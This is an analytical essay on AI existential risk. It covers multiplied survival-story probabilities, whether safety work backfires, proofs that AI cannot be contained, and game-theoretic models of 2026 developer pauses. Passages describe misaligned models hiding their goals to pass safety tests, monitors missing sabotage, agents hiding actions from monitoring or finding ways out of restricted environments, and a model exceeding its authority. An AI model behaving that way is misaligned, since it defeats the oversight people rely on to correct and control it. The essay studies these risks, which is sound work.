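|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI | Progress has been fast, and millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
| A ban | People prohibit research that would lead to it | Each developer gains by continuing while others stop |
| Harmless goals | Powerful AI has no reason to destroy people | It may compete with them for resources or resist their control |
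| Reliable oversight | People detect and disable every dangerous system | Every method of oversight depends on something fallible |

If technical limits exist, humanity is safe from this danger whatever people do. But nobody can choose whether they exist, so they are not a safeguard. The other three stories depend on how people act.

An AI that cared only about mathematics, or that left for another part of the galaxy, would spare humanity even if its goals weren't especially kind. But developers want useful systems, so if their first powerful AI flew away, they would presumably build another. The danger would remain for as long as people kept building new systems.

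Oversight has a similar problem, because developers whose systems seem safe have a reason to make them more powerful, until the old methods of oversight no longer suffice. Oversight is harder still over a long period because small yearly risks add up, as they do with epidemics. Keeping the total risk below 10% over a thousand years requires a yearly risk of no more than about 0.01%.

### Multiplying the failures

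Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of disaster is the product of four probabilities: that technical limits fail, that a ban fails given that they have, and so on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. The table gives their example values for the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

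| | Technical limits | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success, but the pessimist's estimate of disaster is more than 6,500 times the optimist's. The table also separates the effect of safeguards from that of luck. For the moderate optimist, technical limits alone leave a 50% risk, and the three safeguards reduce it to 6%. Even for the pessimist, the safeguards reduce the risk substantially, from 90% to 66%.

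Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that dismissing the danger requires unreasonable confidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that either technical limits or a ban will save humanity. To keep the overall risk below 5%, either harmless AI goals or oversight must then prevent disaster in more than 90% of the cases where technical limits and a ban both fail.

That follows, but the structure of the calculation can influence the answer. It assumes that destruction will happen unless something prevents it. Someone who sees no reason why powerful AI would harm people might put the chance of harmless goals at 99%, and nothing in the framework shows that she is wrong. The answer also depends on the number of steps, so putting 50% on every step is not a neutral way to express ignorance. Doing so gives a risk of 6% with these four stories but 1.6% with the Sienickis' six barriers.

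### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that each of the four barriers, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the world is a difficult one, in which each barrier fails 90% of the time, and an even chance that it is an easy one, in which each fails 10% of the time. Each barrier still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is:

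0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328, or about 33%

The risk is more than five times as high, although no barrier has become less reliable on average. If the four barriers always failed together, the risk would be 50%.

Multiplying the probabilities still works in this example because each one is conditional on the earlier failures. The first barrier fails with probability 50%, the second with probability 82% if the first has failed, the third with 89% if the first two have failed, and the fourth with 90% if the first three have failed. The probabilities rise because each failure is evidence that the world is a difficult one. Using 50% for all four would be a mistake, even though each barrier, taken alone, appears to have a 50% chance of failing.

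A race between developers could cause several safeguards to fail together, because it makes a ban less likely and leaves less time for research on alignment and oversight. Concealment could do the same, since a system that can hide its goals from the people training it can probably also hide them from the people monitoring it.

Replacing one of the four barriers with one that also fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower the risk in the example from 33% to 18%. A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can therefore reduce risk more than a good one of the same kind, which supports the Sienickis' advice.

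Dependence can also reduce the risk. Governments might fail to ban powerful AI because it keeps behaving well, and it might behave well because its goals are harmless. In that case, the failure of a ban would make the next story more likely to succeed. Nobody has measured these relationships, so a figure of 6% or 66% shows what a set of assumptions implies rather than estimating the actual danger.

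### Whether safety work could backfire

When one barrier succeeds, it can also weaken another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and some years later a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a general argument against safety work. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so instead of breaking a few bones she may be killed, and it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

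1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work makes AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

A failure here means something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. For example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't help it become more dangerous.

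Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. *Optimists* reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that precision is harder than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard takes far more skill than hitting the wall. AI could also improve safety, but then safety and danger would keep overtaking each other, and a single period with danger ahead might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

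*Mitigators* accept that failures will happen but try to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. The paper replies that undoing harm is often harder than causing it, and nobody can bring back the dead. It concedes that some measures can both prevent failures and limit their damage, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and give her something to grab if she fell.

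*Holists* object to looking only at the first failure. People might learn more from a larger accident, the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm, or a worse disaster might be coming anyway, in which case people should at least prevent the smaller ones before it. The paper finds none of these replies convincing, but admits it has no decisive answer to someone who thinks that a large first failure would end AI development for good, while a small one would not.

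The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that a failure will eventually happen even with safety work. Suppose that without safety work a failure is certain and does 1 unit of damage, while with safety work the chance of ever having a failure is f and the damage is D. If only the first failure counts, safety work makes things worse only if f × D is greater than 1. If a later failure would be ten times as bad, safety work is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of ever having one to below 10%. That may be hard to achieve, but the premise rules it out by assuming that f is 100%.

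The calculation also favours the argument by ignoring everything after the first failure. Without safety work, people might suffer the small disaster in 2030, carry on, and suffer the large one in 2045 as well. And the damage may have a ceiling. Once an AI could kill everyone, a further delay can hardly raise the number of deaths, and it gives people more years to live. (The paper suggests that there could be fates worse than extinction, such as permanent enslavement.)

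Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against measures that let AI development continue. The third premise would not hold for a ban on building more powerful AI, because a ban would keep AI weaker when it first fails. The paper mentions restrictions on research among the policies its argument might support.

Small AI disasters might lead to a ban, though accidents don't reliably have this effect. The *Hindenburg* fire ended the use of passenger airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that for an accident to lead to a ban, it would have to be clearly due to AI and hard to blame on a flaw that developers could easily fix. They add that a near miss might be enough. If so, investigating and publicising near misses would provide some of the same warning without anybody dying.

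### What the impossibility proofs prove

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can control superintelligent AI with present methods. Other researchers make the stronger claim that no method can work. That claim requires a general reason why control is impossible, like the one that rules out perpetual motion machines, and some researchers have looked for one in mathematics.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offer a proof in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Suppose a checker could examine any program and determine correctly whether it will ever harm people. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P sealed off from the world and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program causes harm if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes.

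Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If one existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the prediction would be wrong. A perfect harm checker cannot exist either, because it could be used to solve the same problem.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a single procedure that has to be right about every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is unsafe, or even that nobody can prove it safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and anyone who reads it can see why. The theorem also has nothing specifically to do with superintelligence. It applies equally to accounting software, which people manage to use. (Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but examining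 every state that a large one could be in would take far longer than the age of the universe.)

A checker can be useful without settling every case. It could return "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and developers could refuse to run any program marked "don't know". This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which guarantees only that some safe programs will be marked "don't know", though these might include all the useful ones.

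Gabriel Melo and colleagues make a similar proposal in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025). They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers could build an AI from a limited set of operations they have already proved to be aligned. Developers would also design it to always stop after a finite number of steps.

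Assembling AI from proven parts answers the claim that mathematics rules out safe AI, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. A system can do great harm before it stops. Steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, so the proof has to cover the whole system. It also requires a precise definition of "harm". And developers train today's models instead of assembling them this way, so the proposal would require a different kind of AI, which might be much less capable.

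In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on Turing's theorem and other results from several fields to conclude that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He argues, among other things, that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. That may be true, but safety doesn't always require exact predictions. For example, a beginner who can't predict a chess program's moves still knows they will all be legal.

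Yampolskiy makes a stronger argument when he says that no safeguard can be perfect. Few people would reject a safeguard that worked 99.9% of the time just because it wasn't perfect, but the objection becomes serious if a single failure is fatal and people have to rely on the safeguard repeatedly for centuries. The difficulty then comes from the number of attempts and the severity of failure, and Turing's theorem adds nothing to it.

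### Doubts about the danger

Some critics think there is little threat to safeguard against. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, that an AI acting on its own is very unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that greater intelligence doesn't automatically lead one species to wipe out another, and that AI depends on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs. Like Kayser-Bril, they worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

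An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because it depends on people for work such as running power stations. But this dependence protects people only until machines can do that work, and a capable system could wait until then. It also does little to prevent an outcome in which people survive and keep the power stations running but no longer decide anything important.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's ability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. In their view, companies would not normally hand important decisions to an AI that hadn't proved reliable in less important ones. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as highly speculative, and they prefer defences outside the model, such as access controls and monitoring, that don't depend on the model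 being aligned.

In Barrett and colleagues' terms, this is mainly an objection to the claim that AI would overpower people. It is strong against stories in which a clever program takes over the world from a single computer, but weaker against a system that people have trusted for years because it behaved well. A patient system with bad goals would also behave well, so a good record in minor tasks would be poor evidence about major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor might fairly answer that this assumes a patience and foresight that nobody has shown such systems will have.

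They also warn that drastic precautions have drawbacks. Restricting AI to a few approved organisations could concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope when something goes wrong. Such a restriction would be hard to justify if the danger were very unlikely.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want sceptics to say which survival story they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor can do this, since theirs is a version of oversight. But sceptics don't bear the whole burden of proof. People who claim that nearly every powerful AI would destroy humanity also need an argument for each step, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could yet answer all the serious objections to the book's case.

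### What tests on today's models can settle

Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations by how far anyone can check a claim about a system. Engineers can test some existing systems thoroughly. They can test others, including today's AI models, only in part, because the conditions of use vary too much. Regulators can't test an aircraft that hasn't been built, but they can judge its design from earlier aircraft and well-established theory. Superintelligent AI has no predecessors and no established theory, so people can judge only the quality of the reasoning about it.

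Experiments on existing systems can still test parts of that reasoning. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which had earned the same reward in training as fetching the coin.

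The experiment shows that a model can score well in training even if it has learned an unintended goal, which is part of the book's argument. It provides no evidence about how often this happens in much larger models, or whether the unintended goals would be dangerous. Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to language models.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests measuring smaller things that bear on the barriers, such as how often monitors notice dangerous behaviour in time to act, and how often people then stop it. Researchers can measure both on present systems. They can't observe whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe, and recovery from small incidents is a poor guide to that. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous also doesn't show that it is inclined to.

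Passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence of alignment as AI systems become more capable, because misaligned systems can hide their goals better. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that is bad at hiding its goals would pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is aligned rises from 50% to 83%. But if a misaligned model could hide its goals well enough to pass 95% of the time too, passing would provide no evidence of alignment, and the probability would stay at 50%.

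Researchers may be able to detect misaligned goals by inspecting a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour, but they can't yet list all the goals a model has learned. Barrett and colleagues recommend gradual deployment, so that people learn from each system before building a stronger one. This works as long as the next system resembles the last. Yudkowsky and Soares think the resemblance ends when a system first becomes able to win a conflict with people, because until then a misaligned system has good reason to behave well.

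A monitor's failures against a weaker model are more informative than its successes. If monitors regularly miss sabotage by a model that is worse than its makers at planning and deception, there is little reason to trust them with a model that is better at both. A monitor that catches every attempt by the weaker model has passed a necessary test, but its developers still have to explain why it would catch the stronger one.

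## The AI slowdowns of 2026

A safeguard that could control advanced AI protects people only if someone adopts it. In 2026 the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused or delayed training several times, usually for a few weeks. These slowdowns are some of the first evidence on whether developers will hold back. Many people in the industry expect they won't, or not for long, because they think someone will build any technology that is valuable enough.

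### The case for inevitability

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark as typical of Silicon Valley in a 2025 Guardian article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*.

Competition and technical progress provide a much stronger argument than Altman's remark. AI that could do most intellectual work would be worth trillions of dollars, and it might give one country a decisive military advantage over others. Several companies, in at least two countries, are trying to build it. A developer that stops loses its share of the gains without preventing anything, because the others carry on. As computer chips and training methods improve, more groups will be able to build such AI. A ban would fail unless it held everywhere and forever.

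Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways such a race could end: somebody stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the competitors destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all continue until they have built superintelligence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Whenever anyone proposes caution, others reply that the rival will rush ahead, so no competitor feels able to stop alone. The essay therefore argues for international limits. Elsewhere, Keep The Future Human says the supposed inevitability is really a choice.

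Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

This reasoning is a forecast of what people will choose, so evidence about how people behave can count against it. Unlike the idle argument about calling a doctor, it doesn't imply that choices make no difference.

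### Inevitable by when

In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) objects that the word "inevitable" needs a date. He points out that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, including human extinction, but this is no reason to bring it about today. He suggests replacing the word with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years.

The chance that a ban on superintelligent AI fails depends heavily on how long the ban has to last. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds superintelligent AI despite the ban, the chance that it happens is 92% over 50 years but only 23% over five. So even if a ban would eventually fail, it might not fail soon.

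Borretti also denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years. He says only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and that they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. They depend on a small group of researchers who move between them. He thinks a government could regulate an industry this concentrated.

But the two leaders may not be far ahead of other companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the two leaders stopped, others might reach the same point within about a year, unless they depend on the leaders' discoveries. Borretti's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that the American and Chinese governments could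 delay superintelligence together than for the claim that two companies could.

Borretti's answer to the economic argument is that people would lose control of superintelligence and so would not receive the profits. This won't persuade a company that expects to stay in control. He adds that societies already give up valuable things out of caution, and says that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere". That is an exaggeration, since dozens of countries have nuclear power stations and China is building many more. On the argument about China, he says its leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone else and don't want to destroy themselves. That may be true, but two governments can both want to avoid a disaster and still not trust each other enough to stop.

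### What history shows

Lovely replies that technology results from human choices, and that people have redirected powerful forces before. For example, scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Borretti mentions that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons, and none has any today.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they don't match AI closely. Cloning a person would earn little money and give no country power over another. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons did so while several others kept theirs, so this history is better evidence that states can limit the spread of a powerful technology than that the leading states will give it up. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

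Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, says in a Carnegie Council podcast that AI reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build. But an outcome can result from human decisions without any one person being able to prevent it. In a traffic jam, every driver chose to take the car, but none of them could have cleared the road by staying at home.

### The race as a table

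Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. The invented numbers show how good each result is for A, then for B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a term that Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* applies to the problem of slowing AI.

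Comparing one column at a time is sound here if A's decision doesn't affect B's, although it misled the patient deciding whether to call a doctor. But Amodei thinks a careful company does influence its rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

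How much influence would be enough? Let p be the probability that B pauses if A pauses, and q the probability that B pauses if A races. The value of each choice to A is:

Pausing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Racing: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

With these payoffs, pausing is better only if p is more than 50 percentage points higher than q. If A's example would persuade a rival one time in five, A would lose more than it gained by pausing, even if the example did some good.

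### When the danger is shared

The table changes if racing could cause a disaster that harms everyone. Suppose this risk costs each developer 2 whenever anybody races.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2, but still does better by racing if B races, with 0 instead of −1. It is stable for both developers to pause or for both to race, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. Which outcome happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

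Let p now be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause, whatever A does. Pausing is worth 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, and racing is worth 2p, so A should pause if p is above 50%. If the loss to everyone from racing is d instead of 2, A should pause if p is above 1/d. A developer who puts that loss at 5 should therefore pause if it sees more than a 20% chance that the other will. A developer who puts the loss below 1 will race however much it trusts its rival.

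Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore fail to pause even if most of them are frightened. If B thinks the shared harm is 0.5, it will race. Even if A thinks the harm is 5, it will race too once it knows what B believes.

The number of rivals also matters. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all of them pause is 59% with five rivals and 35% with ten. At a shared cost of 2, A should pause if it has five rivals and race if it has ten. So Borretti's observation that few companies can advance the frontier is important even if he slightly undercounts them.

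In this table, A alone cannot avoid the disaster risk, because B's racing is enough to cause it. A and B can avoid it together, and so can a government with authority over both.

The result also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the shared harm is 2 if one developer races and 4 if both do. If B races, A then gets −1 by pausing and −2 by racing, so pausing is better whatever B does. There is a similar disagreement about Anthropic. Amodei says the company was founded on the idea that its presence would reduce the overall risk from AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too, and that its safety standard is still "woefully inadequate".

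### Why verification matters

If developers can check on each other, they can sometimes escape even the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B agree to pause, and B will start racing as soon as it catches A cheating. In the first table, A gets 4 by cheating if B doesn't notice, and about 2 if B does. If the chance that B notices is v, A gets 4 − 2v on average by cheating. Keeping the agreement gets A 3, which is more whenever v is above 50%. In practice, B also has to notice before A's lead is too large to close.

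In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in the industry to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement. Racing also differs in that drivers can see the other cars and officials punish anyone who overtakes.

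*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who would have roughly the same access as an AI company's employees and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this in September, without waiting for others, and had begun working with evaluators by November.

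The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Outside evaluators can't report on a company that refuses to let them in, so they would do little to reassure an American company about a secret Chinese project.

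### What the companies did

Early in 2026, AI developers seemed more likely to keep racing than to slow down. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy fits the first table, in which a developer that pauses while its rival races gets the worst result.

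In July the "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for a coordinated slowdown. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call that month for governments to set up a framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that a petition with more than 1,000 signatures from technology workers asked the American government to support a slowdown. A company can consistently support a joint pause while continuing to race, because in both tables everybody does better if all pause than if all race. For the same reason, a company's signature is little evidence of what it will do alone.

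Over the following months the companies took more costly steps.

| Announced in 2026 | What the company did | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Two weeks | A security incident |
| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Until late August | Concern about the model's hacking ability and behaviour |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | A security incident |
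| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |

Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI spent part of its September pause using AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found some, and the company fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October.

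These events disprove the literal claim that no developer can stop while others continue. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for long. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, an 11-day pause gives up about an eighth of its lead, and a six-week delay gives up nearly half.

OpenAI's two training pauses also followed incidents involving its own models. A company may pause after an incident to protect people, but it may also be protecting itself from regulators and customers. Waiting for an incident before pausing works only if a small failure comes before a catastrophic one, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

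The shelved release is a slightly different case. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority in tests. OpenAI gave up the income from a finished product, at least for a time. But customers may not want a product that goes beyond its instructions, so commercial caution could have led to the same decision. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally.

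### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a developer will hold back voluntarily, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of training from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve alignment and model security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, will move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

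How a developer uses a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk, but a six-week pause provides only a small part of that time.

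Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. This is less than a quarter of the wait in the law Amodei proposes, which would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model this way. The race tables suggest that Anthropic chose a shorter wait because a long one puts a company at a much greater disadvantage if its rivals don't have to wait too, though a critic could call the difference hypocritical. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments and says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

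The delay may also have cost less than it seems. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. The rest, about $250 million a week, went on training, research, free users and other uses. That comes to $1.5 billion over six weeks, of which a delay would save only part, but the newspaper suggests that slower development could please shareholders.

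If so, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice profit for safety. It is also evidence against the inevitability argument, which depends on pausing being expensive. In the first table, a developer facing a racing rival loses 1 by pausing. Pausing becomes the better choice if it saves the developer more than 1 in computing costs.

OpenAI published its own proposals the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The company says it has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals will apply, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. A developer in the second table also has to decide without knowing whether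 the other will pause.

### What governments did

In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord might help the companies trust one another by making their behaviour somewhat easier to observe, but it doesn't change what a company gains by racing.

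The US administration was unwilling to slow the whole industry, but it had stopped particular models a few months earlier. Axios reports that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, and that one later returned in limited form with more safeguards. It is less clear whether the government could stop foreign developers. In September, the United States and China took a first step towards cooperation by agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

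By the end of November, no national law required the leading American developers to slow down. Congress was considering several bills, including one that would permanently ban superintelligence, and Lotz expected calls for restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifted. Any forecast of whether Washington will act would have to allow for such shifts.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

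In 1948, the American sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that comes true because people act on it. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay them all at once.

Belief in an AI race can work the same way, but only if the second table is right. In that table, a developer that thinks its rival will probably race should race too. If both think so, both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right, even though both would have paused if they had expected a pause. In the first table, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so changing the developers' beliefs about each other would not change their choices.

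*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and describes humanity's passage through powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". These statements are compatible, since AI could be certain to arrive without being certain to destroy us. But Amodei's reason for thinking doom self-fulfilling might also apply to the arrival of powerful AI. If companies build it partly because they believe others will, their belief helps make it inevitable.

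A forecast can also be *self-defeating*, if people act on a warning and so prevent what it predicted. Forecasters can sometimes allow for this. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40% if nobody publishes a warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads people to take precautions that lower the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 40% will cause the risk to fall to 20%, and she will seem to have exaggerated. To be accurate, she has to publish a figure f for which:

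f = 40 − 0.5f

Her forecast will be accurate if she publishes about 27%, because the precautions people then take lower the risk to that figure. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a figure exists under fairly general conditions, provided that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. In the AI race there may be two accurate forecasts, one that everybody will race and one that everybody will pause. A forecaster whom every developer trusted could then bring about either result by predicting it.

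### Whether belief in inevitability makes people give up

Experiments outside AI suggest that believing a change is inevitable can alter people's attitudes to it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told people about a proposed reduction in speed limits. Compared with another group, people who read that the change was certain viewed it more favourably, while those who read that there was still a small chance it would not happen viewed it less favourably. If people respond similarly to AI, those told that it is unstoppable may become more comfortable with it, while those who think there is a chance of stopping it may become more determined to try.

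*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), a study of elections, came closer to measuring action. It found that people became more certain of the result when they saw a candidate's probability of winning than when they saw the expected vote share. In a game where voting cost money, participants were less likely to vote when the odds were lopsided. That can be sensible, because one vote is less likely to matter in a lopsided election.

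Other experiments tried to weaken people's belief in free will, for example by giving them a text that argued against it. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues combined 145 of these experiments in a 2022 analysis. Participants believed in free will slightly less afterward, but after allowing for publication bias, the researchers found little evidence that this changed how people behaved. A general belief that everything is determined may therefore matter less than a specific belief that one's own action won't help.

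None of these experiments was about AI, and most participants were members of the public or students. The results may predict fairly well whether voters will support a slowdown, but they are a poor guide to whether the head of an AI company will pause, because that decision depends on what he expects a few rivals to do.
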